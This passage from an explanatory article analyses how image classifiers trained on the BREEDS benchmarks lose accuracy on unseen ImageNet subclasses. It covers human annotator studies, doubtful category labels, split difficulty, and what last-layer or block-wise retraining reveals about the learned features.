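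Relative accuracy can also be computed after subtracting chance from both accuracies, so that it reflects only performance beyond guessing. For ResNet-50, this changes relative accuracy from 0.68 to 0.65 on Entity-13, from 0.57 to 0.56 on Entity-30, from 0.63 to 0.60 on Living-17, and from 0.47 to 0.45 on Non-living-26. The correction is small because the networks are far above chance, and the order of the four tasks stays the same.

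The benchmarks rank differently when compared by the ratio of target error to source error. For ResNet-50, this ratio is 4.4 in Entity-13, 4.5 in Entity-30, 4.9 in Non-living-26 and 5.5 in Living-17. Living-17 has the highest ratio, although its drop in accuracy is the second smallest, because its source error is only 7.6% and the same number of extra mistakes is therefore a larger multiple. An engineer who has planned for a certain number of mistakes may care about this ratio, while the drop is more useful for estimating how many more photographs a model will get wrong.

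### Do more accurate networks hold up better?

A network that is better on the source is usually better on the target too. It is less obvious whether it also keeps a larger share of its accuracy. To find out, Santurkar and colleagues used AlexNet as a reference point. They took the share of source accuracy that AlexNet keeps and asked what target accuracy every other network would have if it kept exactly the same share:

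baseline target accuracy = s × (AlexNet's target accuracy / AlexNet's source accuracy)

When target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy, this baseline is a straight line through the origin and AlexNet's result. A network above the line has a higher relative accuracy than AlexNet. Santurkar and colleagues found that networks with higher source accuracy generally lay above the line, and concluded that more accurate models also tend to be more robust to this shift.

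They plotted AlexNet's accuracies without listing them, so the numbers in this example come from the retraining by Su and colleagues. On Living-17, their AlexNet scored 86.8% on the source and 53.8% on the target, so it kept 62% of its accuracy. ResNet-18 scored 90.1% on the source. Keeping 62% of that would have given it 55.8% on the target, but it scored 61.4%. A vision transformer, a newer design that usually needs a lot of training data, scored only 79.8% on the source. Keeping 62% would have given it 49.5% on the target, but it scored 42.5%. This fits the same pattern, since the network with the lowest source accuracy also kept the smallest share of it.

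However, a network can beat this baseline without losing fewer points. Suppose every network lost 35 points. A network with a source accuracy of 80% would keep 56% of it, and one with 90% would keep 61%, so relative accuracy would rise with source accuracy. The finding that networks with higher source accuracy keep a larger share of it is therefore weaker than a finding that they lose fewer points.

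On Non-living-26, whether ResNet-50 is more robust than AlexNet depends on the measure used. In the same retraining, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 75.7% to 39.8% and ResNet-50's from 84.0% to 45.3%. ResNet-50 kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy (54% against 53%), which places it above the baseline, but it lost more percentage points (38.6 against 35.9). On Living-17, both measures narrowly favour ResNet-50.

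The pattern does not hold on every dataset. On iNaturalist, AlexNet had a source accuracy of only 68.6% but kept 89% of it on unseen species, the largest share of the five networks in the study. ResNet-50 started at 76.2% and kept 83%, but its target accuracy was still 2.4 points higher than AlexNet's. A developer who only wants the most correct labels on new species would therefore choose ResNet-50, despite its larger drop.

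The three ResNets in the original BREEDS results provide little evidence about how accuracy loss varies across architectures. Their source accuracies are within two points of one another in every task, and the differences in the share of that accuracy they keep on unseen subclasses are small enough to be chance. Any trend across architectures depends mostly on how the ResNets compare with older and weaker networks such as AlexNet.

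### Why the drops do not rank the tasks

ResNet-50's accuracy drops by 46 points on unseen subclasses in Non-living-26 and by 34 points in Living-17. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that networks generalize less well about objects than about animals. Santurkar and colleagues caution against comparing accuracies between tasks, because the tasks differ in several respects at once.

Entity-13 has the smallest drop in accuracy even though its superclasses are the broadest, so breadth can't be the only factor. Generalizing from airliners and speedboats to a balloon, all "craft" in Entity-13, should be harder than generalizing from two kinds of bear to two others in Living-17.

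Entity-13 is easier in other ways. It has 13 superclasses, so each photograph has 12 possible wrong answers, compared with 29 in Entity-30. It also has more training data per superclass, with up to 13,000 images from ten source subclasses, compared with 5,200 from four in Entity-30 and 2,600 from two in Living-17 and Non-living-26.

Training on more subclasses can reduce the drop in accuracy, even when the number of images stays the same. Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on their 25 broad ImageNet categories, using one, two, three or four subclasses per category and keeping the number of images per category fixed. Accuracy on unseen subclasses rose from 26.1% with one subclass to 35.9% with two, 44.4% with three and 45.8% with four. Source accuracy rose much less, from 79.8% to 85.8%, so the drop shrank from about 54 points to 40. A benchmark's designers can therefore change the drop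 considerably by choosing how many subclasses to put in the source.

This may also partly explain the small drops on iNaturalist. Each order there has an average of 137 training species, so an unseen species probably has a close relative in the training data. In Living-17, by contrast, the held-out bears have only two training species to resemble.

Living-17 and Non-living-26 make a closer comparison because they have the same number of subclasses per superclass and almost the same number of images. But Non-living-26 has nine more superclasses, and some of them are similar, such as "bus", "car" and "truck". Its target subclasses include a recreational vehicle that counts as a bus and a police van that counts as a car. Living-17 also has similar superclasses, such as "dog", "wolf" and "fox". The 12-point difference between the drops could come from the number of superclasses, how similar they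 are, a real difference between animals and objects, or the random choice of subclasses. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time, as Su and colleagues did with the number of subclasses.

Comparing networks on the same task and split avoids most of these problems. The superclasses, training images and test photographs are then the same for every network, so any difference in target accuracy comes from the network, its training or chance. For Living-17, the confidence interval of ±2.4 points roughly indicates how much of a difference could be due to chance, although retraining from different random weights would add some variation.

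## Is the test fair, and do people pass it?

A large accuracy drop counts against a network only if someone could reasonably have expected it to do better. The case for blaming the network has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The target photographs belong to the same category as the source photographs.
2. The source photographs are enough to identify that category.
3. People who see only the source photographs can classify the target photographs.
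4. Therefore, when a network's accuracy drops on the target, the network is at fault.

Santurkar and colleagues say that the source and target must capture the same high-level task, since otherwise no learner could generalize from one to the other. They ran a study with human annotators to check that the source and target met this requirement.

### What the annotators did

The researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw two unlabeled groups of 20 source photographs, one from each of two superclasses, and sorted 12 new photographs into those groups. For bears and parrots, one group would show sloth bears and American black bears, and the other would show macaws and lorikeets. The new photographs would show brown bears, polar bears, African greys and cockatoos. As a control, workers also sorted new photographs of the source subclasses.

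Santurkar and colleagues paired each superclass with three others chosen at random and gave each task to three workers, paying each worker $0.15 per task. They also cropped the photographs to 224 by 224 pixels, the size the networks receive.

This design yields 36 judgments for each pair of superclasses in each condition, and about 1,800 for all of Living-17. If workers are right 90% of the time and their judgments are independent, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points for the whole task but 5 points for a single pair. The study can therefore measure average human accuracy fairly well, but not accuracy on a particular pair.

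Workers did well on new photographs of the source subclasses and were only slightly less accurate on the target subclasses. In the 2020 version of the paper by Santurkar and colleagues, the drop on Entity-30 and Living-17 was within the confidence interval, so it may be due to chance.

The researchers plotted the workers' accuracy but did not list the numbers. In their charts of accuracy on individual target pairs, the axis starts at 50% for three of the tasks and at 20% for Non-living-26. At 20% accuracy, workers would mostly be choosing the wrong group. But the charts also include pairs from a rival set of categories, so they do not show whether workers did this badly on any BREEDS pair.

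### Did editing WordNet help?

The comparison categories came from groupings that Huh and colleagues had built automatically from the unedited WordNet hierarchy. For each BREEDS task, Santurkar and colleagues chose the grouping whose number of superclasses was closest to the task's and gave workers the same sorting job.

| Task | Possible pairs | Pairs tested, at most | Unedited WordNet grouping |
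|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 78 | 39 | bottom-up, 36 classes |
| Entity-30 | 435 | 90 | top-down, 127 classes |
| Living-17 | 136 | 51 | bottom-up, 753 classes, living things only |
| Non-living-26 | 325 | 78 | bottom-up, 345 classes, non-living things only |

Workers were more accurate on the BREEDS categories in all four comparisons, even when the new photographs came from the source subclasses. That condition involves no shift between subclasses, so the difference must come from how well the 20 photographs show what a group has in common. This supports the decision to remove abstract nodes such as "covering".

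The comparison is cleaner for some tasks than for others. The 36-class grouping contains abstract, overlapping categories of the kind the researchers wanted to remove. The 753-class grouping divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into groups averaging only 1.3 classes each. Two random groups of living things from it may be close relatives, such as two kinds of dog, which workers could confuse even if the categories are sensible. Workers' lower accuracy on this grouping is therefore weaker evidence that the edits improved the hierarchy.

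### How people compare with a network

Santurkar and colleagues compared the workers with DenseNet-121, their most accurate network. To give it the same two-way choice, they took its answer to be whichever superclass in the pair it gave the higher probability. DenseNet-121 did significantly better than the workers on source photographs and worse on target photographs.

Neither poor target photographs nor careless workers explains this reversal well. Poor photographs would have hurt the workers too. If a fraction q of the workers' answers were coin flips, the measured drop would be 1 − q times the true one, so with a fifth of the answers random, a true drop of 5 points would appear as 4. The workers' lower accuracy on the source is unsurprising, because they had seen 20 photographs of each superclass, while a network for Living-17 is trained on about 2,600.

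However, choosing between two categories is much easier than choosing among 17. Suppose a network ranks the correct superclass in place r out of K. It gives the right answer in a fraction

(K − r) / (K − 1)

of its two-way choices. If a network ranks "bear" third of 17 for some photograph, the full task counts an error, but the network would still choose "bear" over 14 of the 16 alternatives, or 87.5% of the time. ResNet-50 has a target accuracy of 58.2% on the full Living-17 task. If the correct superclass came second whenever the network was wrong, its two-way accuracy would be 97%. If the correct superclass fell at random among the lower places, two-way accuracy would be 78%.

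Comparing the workers' two-way accuracy with ResNet-50's 58.2% would therefore be misleading. The two-way result also doesn't show that workers would do equally well with 17 unnamed groups. A person who is right in 95% of two-way choices, with independent errors, would pick the correct group over all 16 alternatives only 44% of the time. Real errors probably cluster on a few difficult photographs, so the true figure would be higher, but the study did not measure it. The study supports the narrower conclusion that people classify unseen subclasses more accurately than DenseNet-121 when both make the same two-way choice.

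### Does hiding the names remove prior knowledge?

People who take part in such a study have also spent years looking at animals and objects. Santurkar and colleagues hid the category names so that workers would rely on the photographs rather than prior knowledge.

Withholding the group's name blocks one shortcut. A worker who saw the name "craft" could reason that a balloon is a kind of aircraft and put it in that group whatever the photographs looked like. Without the name, the worker has to find something that the airliners, speedboats and space shuttles have in common. The study therefore tests whether people can learn the category from photographs.

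Anyone who looks at 20 photographs of sloth bears and black bears will think of the word "bear" without help. Almost every adult also knows that polar bears are bears and has seen pictures of them. The target subclasses were new to the workers only within the study, whereas they are entirely new to a network that starts from random weights. In this respect a worker resembles a network pretrained on all of ImageNet, so Xian and colleagues' objection to pretraining on test classes also applies to people.

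A stricter comparison would use categories the workers had never seen, such as families of invented creatures that share a body plan. If people still generalized from a few members to the rest, prior knowledge of the particular animals could not explain it. They would still have a lifetime's experience of how bodies and surfaces look in general, which no choice of images can remove.

The human study is good evidence that the BREEDS categories make sense to people, but it gives little reason to think a learner could work them out from the source photographs alone.

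### Do the target photographs belong to the category?

Most of the published groupings are uncontroversial. Nobody disputes that a gorilla is an ape or that a violin is a stringed instrument. These three superclasses are more doubtful:

| Task | Superclass | Source subclasses | Target subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | footwear | clog, Loafer, maillot, running shoe | sandal, knee pad, cowboy boot, Christmas stocking |
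| Entity-30 | fruit | strawberry, pineapple, jackfruit, Granny Smith | buckeye, corn, ear, acorn |
| Non-living-26 | timepiece | digital watch, stopwatch | parking meter, digital clock |

The problem with "footwear" starts in ImageNet itself. Kisel and colleagues point out that ImageNet has two "maillot" classes, one for each meaning of the word (tights and a swimsuit). Tights are closer to footwear than swimsuits are, since they cover the feet, but the photographs in the two classes may not match the two meanings. *Confident Learning* (2019) describes an algorithm that searches for label errors by comparing a model's predictions with the given labels. Applied to ImageNet's training set, the algorithm flagged "maillot" as a class that appears twice.

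If the "maillot" photographs in Entity-30 show swimsuits, a quarter of the training photographs labeled "footwear" show swimwear. The target subclasses of another superclass, "garment", include swimming trunks. A network that called them footwear would be generalizing sensibly from its training labels, but its answer would be marked wrong. In Entity-13, "maillot" is an "accessory" and "bikini" is a "garment".

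Some target subclasses of "footwear" also fit the class poorly. Only the sandal and the cowboy boot are ordinary shoes, while a knee pad does not go on the foot and a Christmas stocking is usually a decoration.

Entity-30's "fruit" label for acorns and ears of corn is defensible in botany, where acorns and grains of corn both count as fruits. Many people would call corn a vegetable, though. Cucumbers, zucchini and squashes are botanical fruits too, but Entity-30 labels them "vegetable". The network is therefore scored by the botanical definition on corn and the culinary one on cucumbers.

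"Corn" and "ear" also overlap with each other. *Confident Learning* lists them among the problems caused by words with several meanings. In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) sorted ImageNet's classes by hand into 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might confuse, and put corn and ear in the same group. The overlap makes Entity-13 easier, because corn is among the source subclasses of "produce" and ear is among the target subclasses. In Entity-30, both are in the target, so corn in effect counts twice.

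Peychev and colleagues grouped acorns and buckeyes with strawberries and Granny Smith apples, as Santurkar and colleagues had done. Their agreement suggests that the choice was not simply careless.

Santurkar and colleagues set out to group objects by how they look, but Entity-30 puts parking meters in the superclass "measuring instrument". Parking meters fit that label by function, since they measure time.

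The human study could easily have missed such cases. A worker choosing between shoes and fruit will put a knee pad with the shoes, and would hesitate only if the other group held sports equipment or clothes. In Entity-30, the 12 new photographs in a task also included an average of only 1.5 from each target subclass, because the two superclasses have eight target subclasses between them.

### How much could doubtful labels matter?

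The doubtful target members are too few to explain the drops in accuracy. Each target subclass has 50 test photographs, so in Entity-30 the knee pads, Christmas stockings, buckeyes, corn, ears and acorns make up 300 of the 6,000. Even if ResNet-50 got all 300 wrong, removing them would raise its target accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.9%, compared with a source accuracy of 89.3%. Removals could close the whole gap only if about 43% of the target photographs, equivalent to roughly 51 of the 120 subclasses, were both unfair and misclassified. In Non-living-26, removing the parking meters would add less than one point to ResNet-50's 41.8%.

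This calculation leaves out the indirect effect of a bad source subclass such as "maillot", which can distort what the network learns about the other subclasses. It also applies only to the average. For "fruit", all the target subclasses are debatable members, so a low score on that superclass is weak evidence that the network fails to generalize.

Ordinary label errors matter less in these benchmarks because many disappear when broad labels replace narrow ones. An expert working with Kisel and colleagues found that only 2% of the validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret" show that species, while 80% show domestic ferrets. Entity-30 places the class under "carnivore", which is also correct for domestic ferrets. Every validation photograph in the "canoe" class shows a kayak, but its superclass in Non-living-26 is "boat", which is correct for both.

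Many ambiguous pairs of ImageNet classes would fall within the same superclass. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) found that for nearly 40% of the ImageNet photographs studied, annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one. One of the pairs it discusses is "rifle" and "assault rifle", and any sensible superclass would contain both.

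Photographs that show several objects are a bigger problem. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation photographs contain objects from more than one class. Peychev and colleagues describe a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence. In Non-living-26, barns belong to "outbuilding" and fences have their own superclass, so a photograph of a barn behind a fence has two reasonable answers, but the test accepts only one.

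Some of a network's apparent mistakes are therefore not mistakes. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had five reviewers examine all 676 apparent errors that a large image model made on 20,000 validation photographs. In 298 cases (44%), the prediction was correct or unclear, or the original label was faulty. Those cases were only about 1.5% of the photographs, but they made up a large share of the apparent errors because the model made so few real mistakes. The 44% figure may not apply to ResNet-50's errors on polar bears.

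Errors and ambiguities of this kind also lower accuracy on the source, so they largely cancel out when source and target accuracy are compared, though perhaps not completely. Peychev and colleagues note that strong models learn to exploit labelling habits, such as which of several objects usually supplies the official label. A network can learn these habits for its training subclasses but has less opportunity to learn them for unseen ones. This would make the drop somewhat larger, though probably not by nearly 30 points.

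### What the training labels leave open

Suppose that every label is correct and every category is sensible. It still doesn't follow that the source photographs are enough to identify the category. In standard training, a network f usually minimizes the loss

L(f) = −(1/n) Σ log f(g(yᵢ) | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is one of n training photographs, yᵢ is its subclass, g(yᵢ) is the superclass of that subclass, and f(g(yᵢ) | xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to the correct superclass. The loss is low when these probabilities are high.

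The training loss is calculated only from source photographs. In the Living-17 source, every photograph labeled "dog" shows a bloodhound or a Pekinese. If a network that has learned "dog" and one that has learned "bloodhound or Pekinese" assign the same probabilities to every source photograph, their losses are equal, however they classify a Great Pyrenees. Neither more photographs of the same two breeds nor a test of source accuracy would distinguish them. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis and does not settle which is right.

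The other superclasses narrow the possibilities but leave more than one. The network must also tell dogs from wolves, and the wolves in the source are coyotes and red wolves, which have erect ears. Bloodhounds and Pekinese have drooping ears, so a network could separate the two superclasses in training by ear shape alone. That rule would work on a Great Pyrenees, which also has drooping ears, but fail on most papillons, whose ears are erect. This example is hypothetical, and networks may well use other features, but nothing in the training labels would correct a network that used this one.

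A narrow rule can still give the right answer, because the network has to choose one of the 17 superclasses. A network that has learned only what bloodhounds and Pekinese look like may still label a Great Pyrenees "dog" if the Great Pyrenees looks even less like a crab, a turtle or a coyote. This is one reason target accuracy can be far above chance even if a network has not learned the category as people understand it.

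When several rules fit the labels, the network's design and training procedure determine which one it learns. Santurkar and colleagues describe methods that alter the training images as imposing a prior, or built-in preference, on the features a model uses. For example, if training makes texture unreliable, the network is more likely to rely on shape. Human workers also had such preferences and already had a concept of a dog, and both helped them choose the intended rule from 20 photographs.

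A network's errors on this test therefore don't show that it overlooked something in its training data, because the data did not determine whether papillons are dogs. There is a much stronger argument that the network tends to learn rules that differ from the ones people want. The workers' results show that better preferences among rules, combined with knowledge of the world, lead to the intended answer. Comparisons between networks trained on the same photographs are fair under either criticism.

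A papillon labelled "wolf" is a mistake under either reading for a person who relies on the classifier, but the difference between the readings matters to whoever has to fix it. Adding a few training photographs of a breed with erect ears would contradict the ear rule, whereas adding a thousand more of bloodhounds would leave it intact. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that more training subclasses help even when the number of photographs stays the same.

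## What makes a split hard, and which part of the network fails?

Several rules can fit the source photographs, so a network's target accuracy depends partly on which new subclasses its rule has to cover. Santurkar and colleagues tested this by keeping the superclasses the same and changing how their subclasses were divided between source and target. They then retrained part of the network to measure how much of the failure comes from its last layer.

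### Easy, random and hard splits

The four published tasks divide subclasses at random, but Santurkar and colleagues also built versions that divide them by distance in the edited hierarchy. In the easier version, source and target subclasses share a parent, so an unseen subclass has a close relative in the training data, while in the harder version they are further apart.

Living-17's turtle class, for example, has two sea turtles (the loggerhead and the leatherback) and two others (the box turtle and the mud turtle). An easy split puts one sea turtle in the source and the other in the target. A hard one might train on the box turtle and the mud turtle and test on the sea turtles, which have flippers instead of feet. Four of the six ways to put two turtles on each side are easy in this sense, so a random split is more likely to be easy than hard. The published Living-17 split is easy for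 turtles, with the leatherback in the source and the loggerhead in the target.

Source accuracy was about the same for all three kinds of split, but target accuracy varied widely and was considerably worse on the hard splits. Source accuracy therefore does not indicate that a network trained on a hard split will do worse on the target subclasses.

A split's difficulty also depends on which subclasses are used for training. In the ten-category experiment from *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, swapping the training and test subclasses changed the drop from 35 points to 22. Distance in the tree can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. One set of subclasses may have been more varied, so the network learned a broader rule from it.

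### Why some superclasses lose more than others

Santurkar and colleagues also measured accuracy separately for each superclass, using AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. Source accuracy was fairly even across the superclasses of a task, but the drop in accuracy on the target subclasses varied widely. They suggest that some superclasses are broader by construction, or that networks are more sensitive to the shift in some of them. The published subclass lists partly support the first explanation.

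| Task | Superclass | Source subclasses | Target subclasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | carnivore | basenji, Bedlington terrier, Italian greyhound, black-footed ferret | Boston bull, Shih-Tzu, otterhound, flat-coated retriever |
| Entity-30 | tool | quill, combination lock, padlock, screw | fountain pen, screwdriver, shovel, torch |
| Non-living-26 | dwelling | palace, monastery | mobile home, yurt |
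| Non-living-26 | car | racer, Model T | police van, ambulance |

The "carnivore" superclass is almost entirely dogs on both sides of the split, and no other superclass in Entity-30 contains a dog, so a network can do well by learning "dog". For "tool", training on the quill may help the network recognize the fountain pen, but nothing in the source looks much like a shovel. "Dwelling" is harder still because the network trains on palaces and monasteries, then has to recognize a yurt, which is a round tent.

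The "car" row points to another cause, which is competition from other superclasses. An ambulance probably looks less like a racing car or a Model T than like a minibus or a fire engine, and the network has learned to call those "bus" and "truck". How hard an unseen subclass is thus depends on its rivals as well as its relatives. For an unseen subclass u, let d(u, s) be the visual distance to a source subclass s, however one chooses to measure it. A rough margin of safety is

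m(u) = (smallest d(u, s) for s in other superclasses) − (smallest d(u, s) for s in u's own superclass)

If m(u) is negative, the most similar thing in the training data has a different label from u, so a network that classifies by similarity will tend to get u wrong.

### Distance in the tree is not distance in looks

By this margin, every unseen subclass is closer in the tree to its own superclass than to any other, because two subclasses of the same superclass meet at that superclass or below it, while subclasses of different superclasses meet only higher up. If a network confuses an ambulance with a bus, it is using a measure of similarity that differs from the tree's.

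In Living-17, the white wolf is a likely example of a hard subclass. It is in the target, and the class hierarchy groups it with the coyote and the red wolf, which are in the source. The source also includes the Arctic fox, which is often white, under "fox". A network that relied on coat colour would classify the white wolf as a fox.

None of the three kinds of split controls for how alike the subclasses look. Easy and hard splits fix only how far apart subclasses are in the tree, and random splits leave even that to chance. Researchers could instead build splits from a measure of visual similarity, for example by asking people to rate pairs of photographs. They could also use another network's features, but which splits counted as hard would then depend partly on that network's biases.

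### Retraining only the last layer

A ResNet-50 classifies a photograph in two stages. All the layers except the last turn the photograph x into 2,048 numbers, called its features and written h(x) here. The last layer then computes a score for each superclass k as a weighted sum of those features:

score of k = w_k · h(x) + b_k

The network predicts the superclass with the highest score. When it classifies a polar bear as a dog, the features may lack the information that separates the two. Or the features may contain that information, but the weights w_k, learned from dark-furred bears, may use it poorly.

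Last-layer retraining helps to separate these possibilities. Santurkar and colleagues did it as follows:

1. Train the whole network on the source.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, so that h(x) can no longer change.
3. Take the training photographs of the target subclasses, with their superclass labels.
4. Adjust only the weights w_k and b_k to fit those labels, for 40,000 steps of 128 photographs each.
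5. Measure accuracy on the target's separate test photographs.

For Living-17, step 4 changes 34,833 parameters (17 × 2,048 weights plus 17 constants). The rest of the network has about 23.5 million. Training goes through the target's photographs (up to 44,200) at least 115 times.

The table gives the results for ResNet-50 after standard training. The last column is the gain from retraining divided by the original accuracy drop.

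| Task | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy before (%) | Target accuracy after (%) | Share of drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% |

Retraining recovers more than half of the drop in every task, so the features must already contain much of the information that separates the superclasses, in a form that a weighted sum can use. For example, features learned from sloth bears and black bears must carry some information that distinguishes polar bears from dogs, or no choice of weights could tell the two apart.

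But the features could be better. Networks that Santurkar and colleagues trained on the target from scratch were more accurate than the retrained ones. Both had the same target labels to learn from, so the remaining gap is probably due to the retrained networks' frozen features. Retraining recovers the smallest share of the accuracy drop on Entity-13, perhaps because its superclasses are so broad that one set of weights for "craft", for example, has to cover balloons, canoes and submarines.

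Retraining also helps explain the hard splits. Before retraining, target accuracy was much lower on hard splits than on easy ones, but afterwards it was comparable across all splits. Hard splits therefore seem to lower accuracy mainly because the last layer's weights suit the target badly, rather than because the features are much worse.

The retrained network's last layer was trained on thousands of labelled photographs of the target subclasses, so those subclasses are no longer unseen. Its 86.0% on Living-17 measures the quality of its features and should not be compared with the 58.2% as a result for generalizing without target labels.

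Santurkar and colleagues also chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, from 13 candidates by test accuracy. Picking the best of 13 noisy scores inflates the result. On Living-17 the standard error is about 0.8 points at this accuracy, so if all 13 rates were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be about 1.4 points too high on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, since all 13 were scored on the same photographs. It can't explain a 28-point gain, but it could matter when two methods differ by one or two points.

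Good accuracy after retraining shows that the features separate the target's bears from its dogs and wolves, but it doesn't show that they group polar bears with black bears. Suppose one feature responds to dark bears and another to white bears. The source-trained layer gives "bear" a large weight on the first feature and none on the second, so it misses polar bears. Retraining puts weight on the second feature and fixes the problem, even though no feature responds to both kinds of bear. A network with 2,048 features has plenty of room for separate features like these.

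### How features fare on more distant concepts

*Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning* (Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues, 2020) introduced the ImageNet-CoG benchmark. It also trains a new last layer on frozen features, and it varies how far the new concepts are from the old ones. The networks are trained on ImageNet-1K, and the unseen concepts come from the rest of the full ImageNet. The researchers removed ancestors of the training classes, everything under "person" and any concept with fewer than 782 images, among others, which left 5,146 candidates.

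They measured the distance between two concepts with Lin similarity, which depends on how much of the tree the concepts' lowest common ancestor covers:

sim(a, b) = 2 × IC(m) / (IC(a) + IC(b)), where IC(c) = −log p(c)

Here m is the lowest common ancestor of a and b, and p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c. Suppose a and b each cover one ten-thousandth of the tree. Their similarity is 0.75 if their lowest common ancestor covers a thousandth of the tree, 0.5 if it covers a hundredth, and 0 if it is "entity", which covers everything. Counting links between nodes would be simpler but less reliable, because WordNet's depth is uneven.

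Sariyildiz and colleagues ranked the candidates by their similarity to the closest ImageNet-1K class and divided the ranking into five levels of 1,000 concepts each. For each level, they trained a new linear classifier on the frozen features to distinguish its concepts, so the task is closer to last-layer retraining than to a plain hierarchy split.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the ImageNet-1K classes and the first four levels. DINO here is a ResNet-50 trained on images without labels, and CLIP is a network trained on captioned pictures from the web.

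| Network | Seen classes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 59.0 | 58.1 |
| DINO | 74.8 | 71.1 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 |
| CLIP | 73.4 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 63.5 | 64.0 |
| ResNet-50, one labelled image per concept | 45.0 | 25.9 | 18.7 | 16.7 | 15.1 |

ResNet-50's accuracy falls as the concepts get more distant, and it is lowest on the fifth level. Some of this drop could be because the distant levels are harder to classify. But as distance grew, the frozen features also fell further behind a ResNet-50 with every layer retrained on each level, so distance does matter.

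CLIP provides another check because it was not trained specifically on the ImageNet-1K classes. It lost 9.4 points between the seen classes and level 4, compared with 17.7 for ResNet-50, so perhaps half of ResNet-50's decline has little to do with what it was trained on. This estimate is rough because CLIP's web images may well include more of the common objects in ImageNet-1K than of the rarer objects in more distant classes.

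The training method also matters. DINO is slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50 on the seen classes but better on every level of unseen ones. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one training image into another and blends their labels, raises accuracy on the seen classes to 78.3% but lowers it on level 3 to 54.7%. A plausible explanation is that training on labels encourages a network to discard details the labels don't require, some of which would have helped with new concepts.

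To classify from a single labelled image, a network needs features that place other photographs of the same concept close to it. With one image per concept (the last row of the table), ResNet-50 is only a third as accurate on level 4 as on the seen classes. With all the images, it is 77% as accurate. Its features can separate most unseen concepts when the last layer is trained on hundreds of labelled examples, but they are much worse at grouping each concept's photographs together. BREEDS retraining used thousands of labels per superclass, so it too may make the features look better organized than they are.

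ImageNet-CoG also gives some reason to take tree distance seriously, despite cases like the ambulance. When Sariyildiz and colleagues re-sorted the same concepts by the similarity of their names and descriptions, the three most distant levels were easier than the three most distant WordNet levels. On average, tree distance predicts difficulty better than this text-based measure.

### Which layers are worth retraining?

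Retraining only the last layer may not be the best choice when labels are scarce, though it is the usual one. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one part of a network at a time and left the rest frozen. They divided ResNet-50 into four consecutive blocks of layers plus the last layer. After training the network on the source, they retrained each part separately on 50 labelled target photographs per superclass, a total of 850 for Living-17 and 1,500 for Entity-30.

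| Layers retrained | Living-17 target accuracy (%) | Entity-30 target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 58.6 |
| All | 92.8 | 79.3 |
| Best single block | 93.2 | 81.2 |

The best choice was a middle block for both tasks, the first block for corrupted images, and the last layer for Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues explain this by where each shift acts. Blur and noise change the pixels, which the early layers process. Waterbirds keeps the same birds and backgrounds but changes how they correlate with the labels, a relationship the last layer handles. A new species of bear has ordinary fur and edges and the usual label, but its parts combine differently. The middle layers plausibly represent such combinations.

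On Living-17, the best block's lead over retraining everything is 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The differences were larger in a second experiment, which started from CLIP. Accuracy on Living-17 was 65.6% without retraining and 77.3% after retraining everything. Retraining the four blocks one at a time gave 75.3%, 81.6%, 86.1% and 82.9%, in order from input to output, and retraining only the last layer gave 72.6%.

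Retraining a single block can beat retraining the whole network, even though it adjusts fewer parameters. Lee and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple network of the form f(x) = vᵀBx, where B is the first layer and v the last. Half of their target data resembles the source, and the other half varies in new directions. B can learn the new directions from a few target examples. If v is retrained as well, it shifts to fit those examples, and the network gets worse on source-like inputs that the examples don't cover. The proof is only suggestive for BREEDS, where the target contains no source subclasses and the best block to retrain is in the middle.

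A difference in the number of labels may explain the contrast between these results and the large gains from last-layer retraining. Santurkar and colleagues had up to 52 times as many target photographs for Living-17, enough to fit a new last layer to whatever features the network computed for polar bears. With 50 photographs per superclass, it may be easier to adjust a middle block so that the network computes features for polar bears that the existing last layer already classifies as "bear". On this reading, the last layer is mismatched to the features of unseen subclasses, and retraining either the last layer or earlier layers can repair much of the mismatch.

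The best block to retrain isn't always the one at fault. Lee and colleagues took a smaller, three-block network trained on tiny photographs and damaged one part at a time by adding noise to its weights. When they damaged the second block, retraining that block restored accuracy to 92.6%, while retraining the last layer reached only 34.8%. But when they damaged the last layer, retraining the third block worked as well as retraining the last layer (92.0% against 91.8%), so a block can evidently make up for a fault in the layer after it.

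The ResNet-50 in the BREEDS experiments had also started from weights trained on ImageNet, so the held-out subclasses were probably not new to it. That would help explain why it scored 80.7% on Living-17 before any retraining, compared with 58.2% for the network that Santurkar and colleagues trained from scratch. Retraining a middle block may partly have restored what the network had already learned about polar bears. Researchers would need to repeat the block-by-block comparison starting from random weights to find which block fails in a network that has never trained on the held-out subclasses.

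## How much do robustness interventions help?

A robustness intervention changes how a network trains so that its answers depend less on particular details of an image. Santurkar and colleagues tried four existing methods on the BREEDS tasks: adversarial training, random erasing, Gaussian noise and stylized images. The largest gain in relative accuracy was about 0.02, and Gaussian noise and stylized images made target accuracy much worse. Other researchers later tested methods that give more weight to rare groups, but these do little for subclasses absent from the training data. Two methods published in 2025 look more promising, but the evidence for both has gaps.

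### How the methods change the training images

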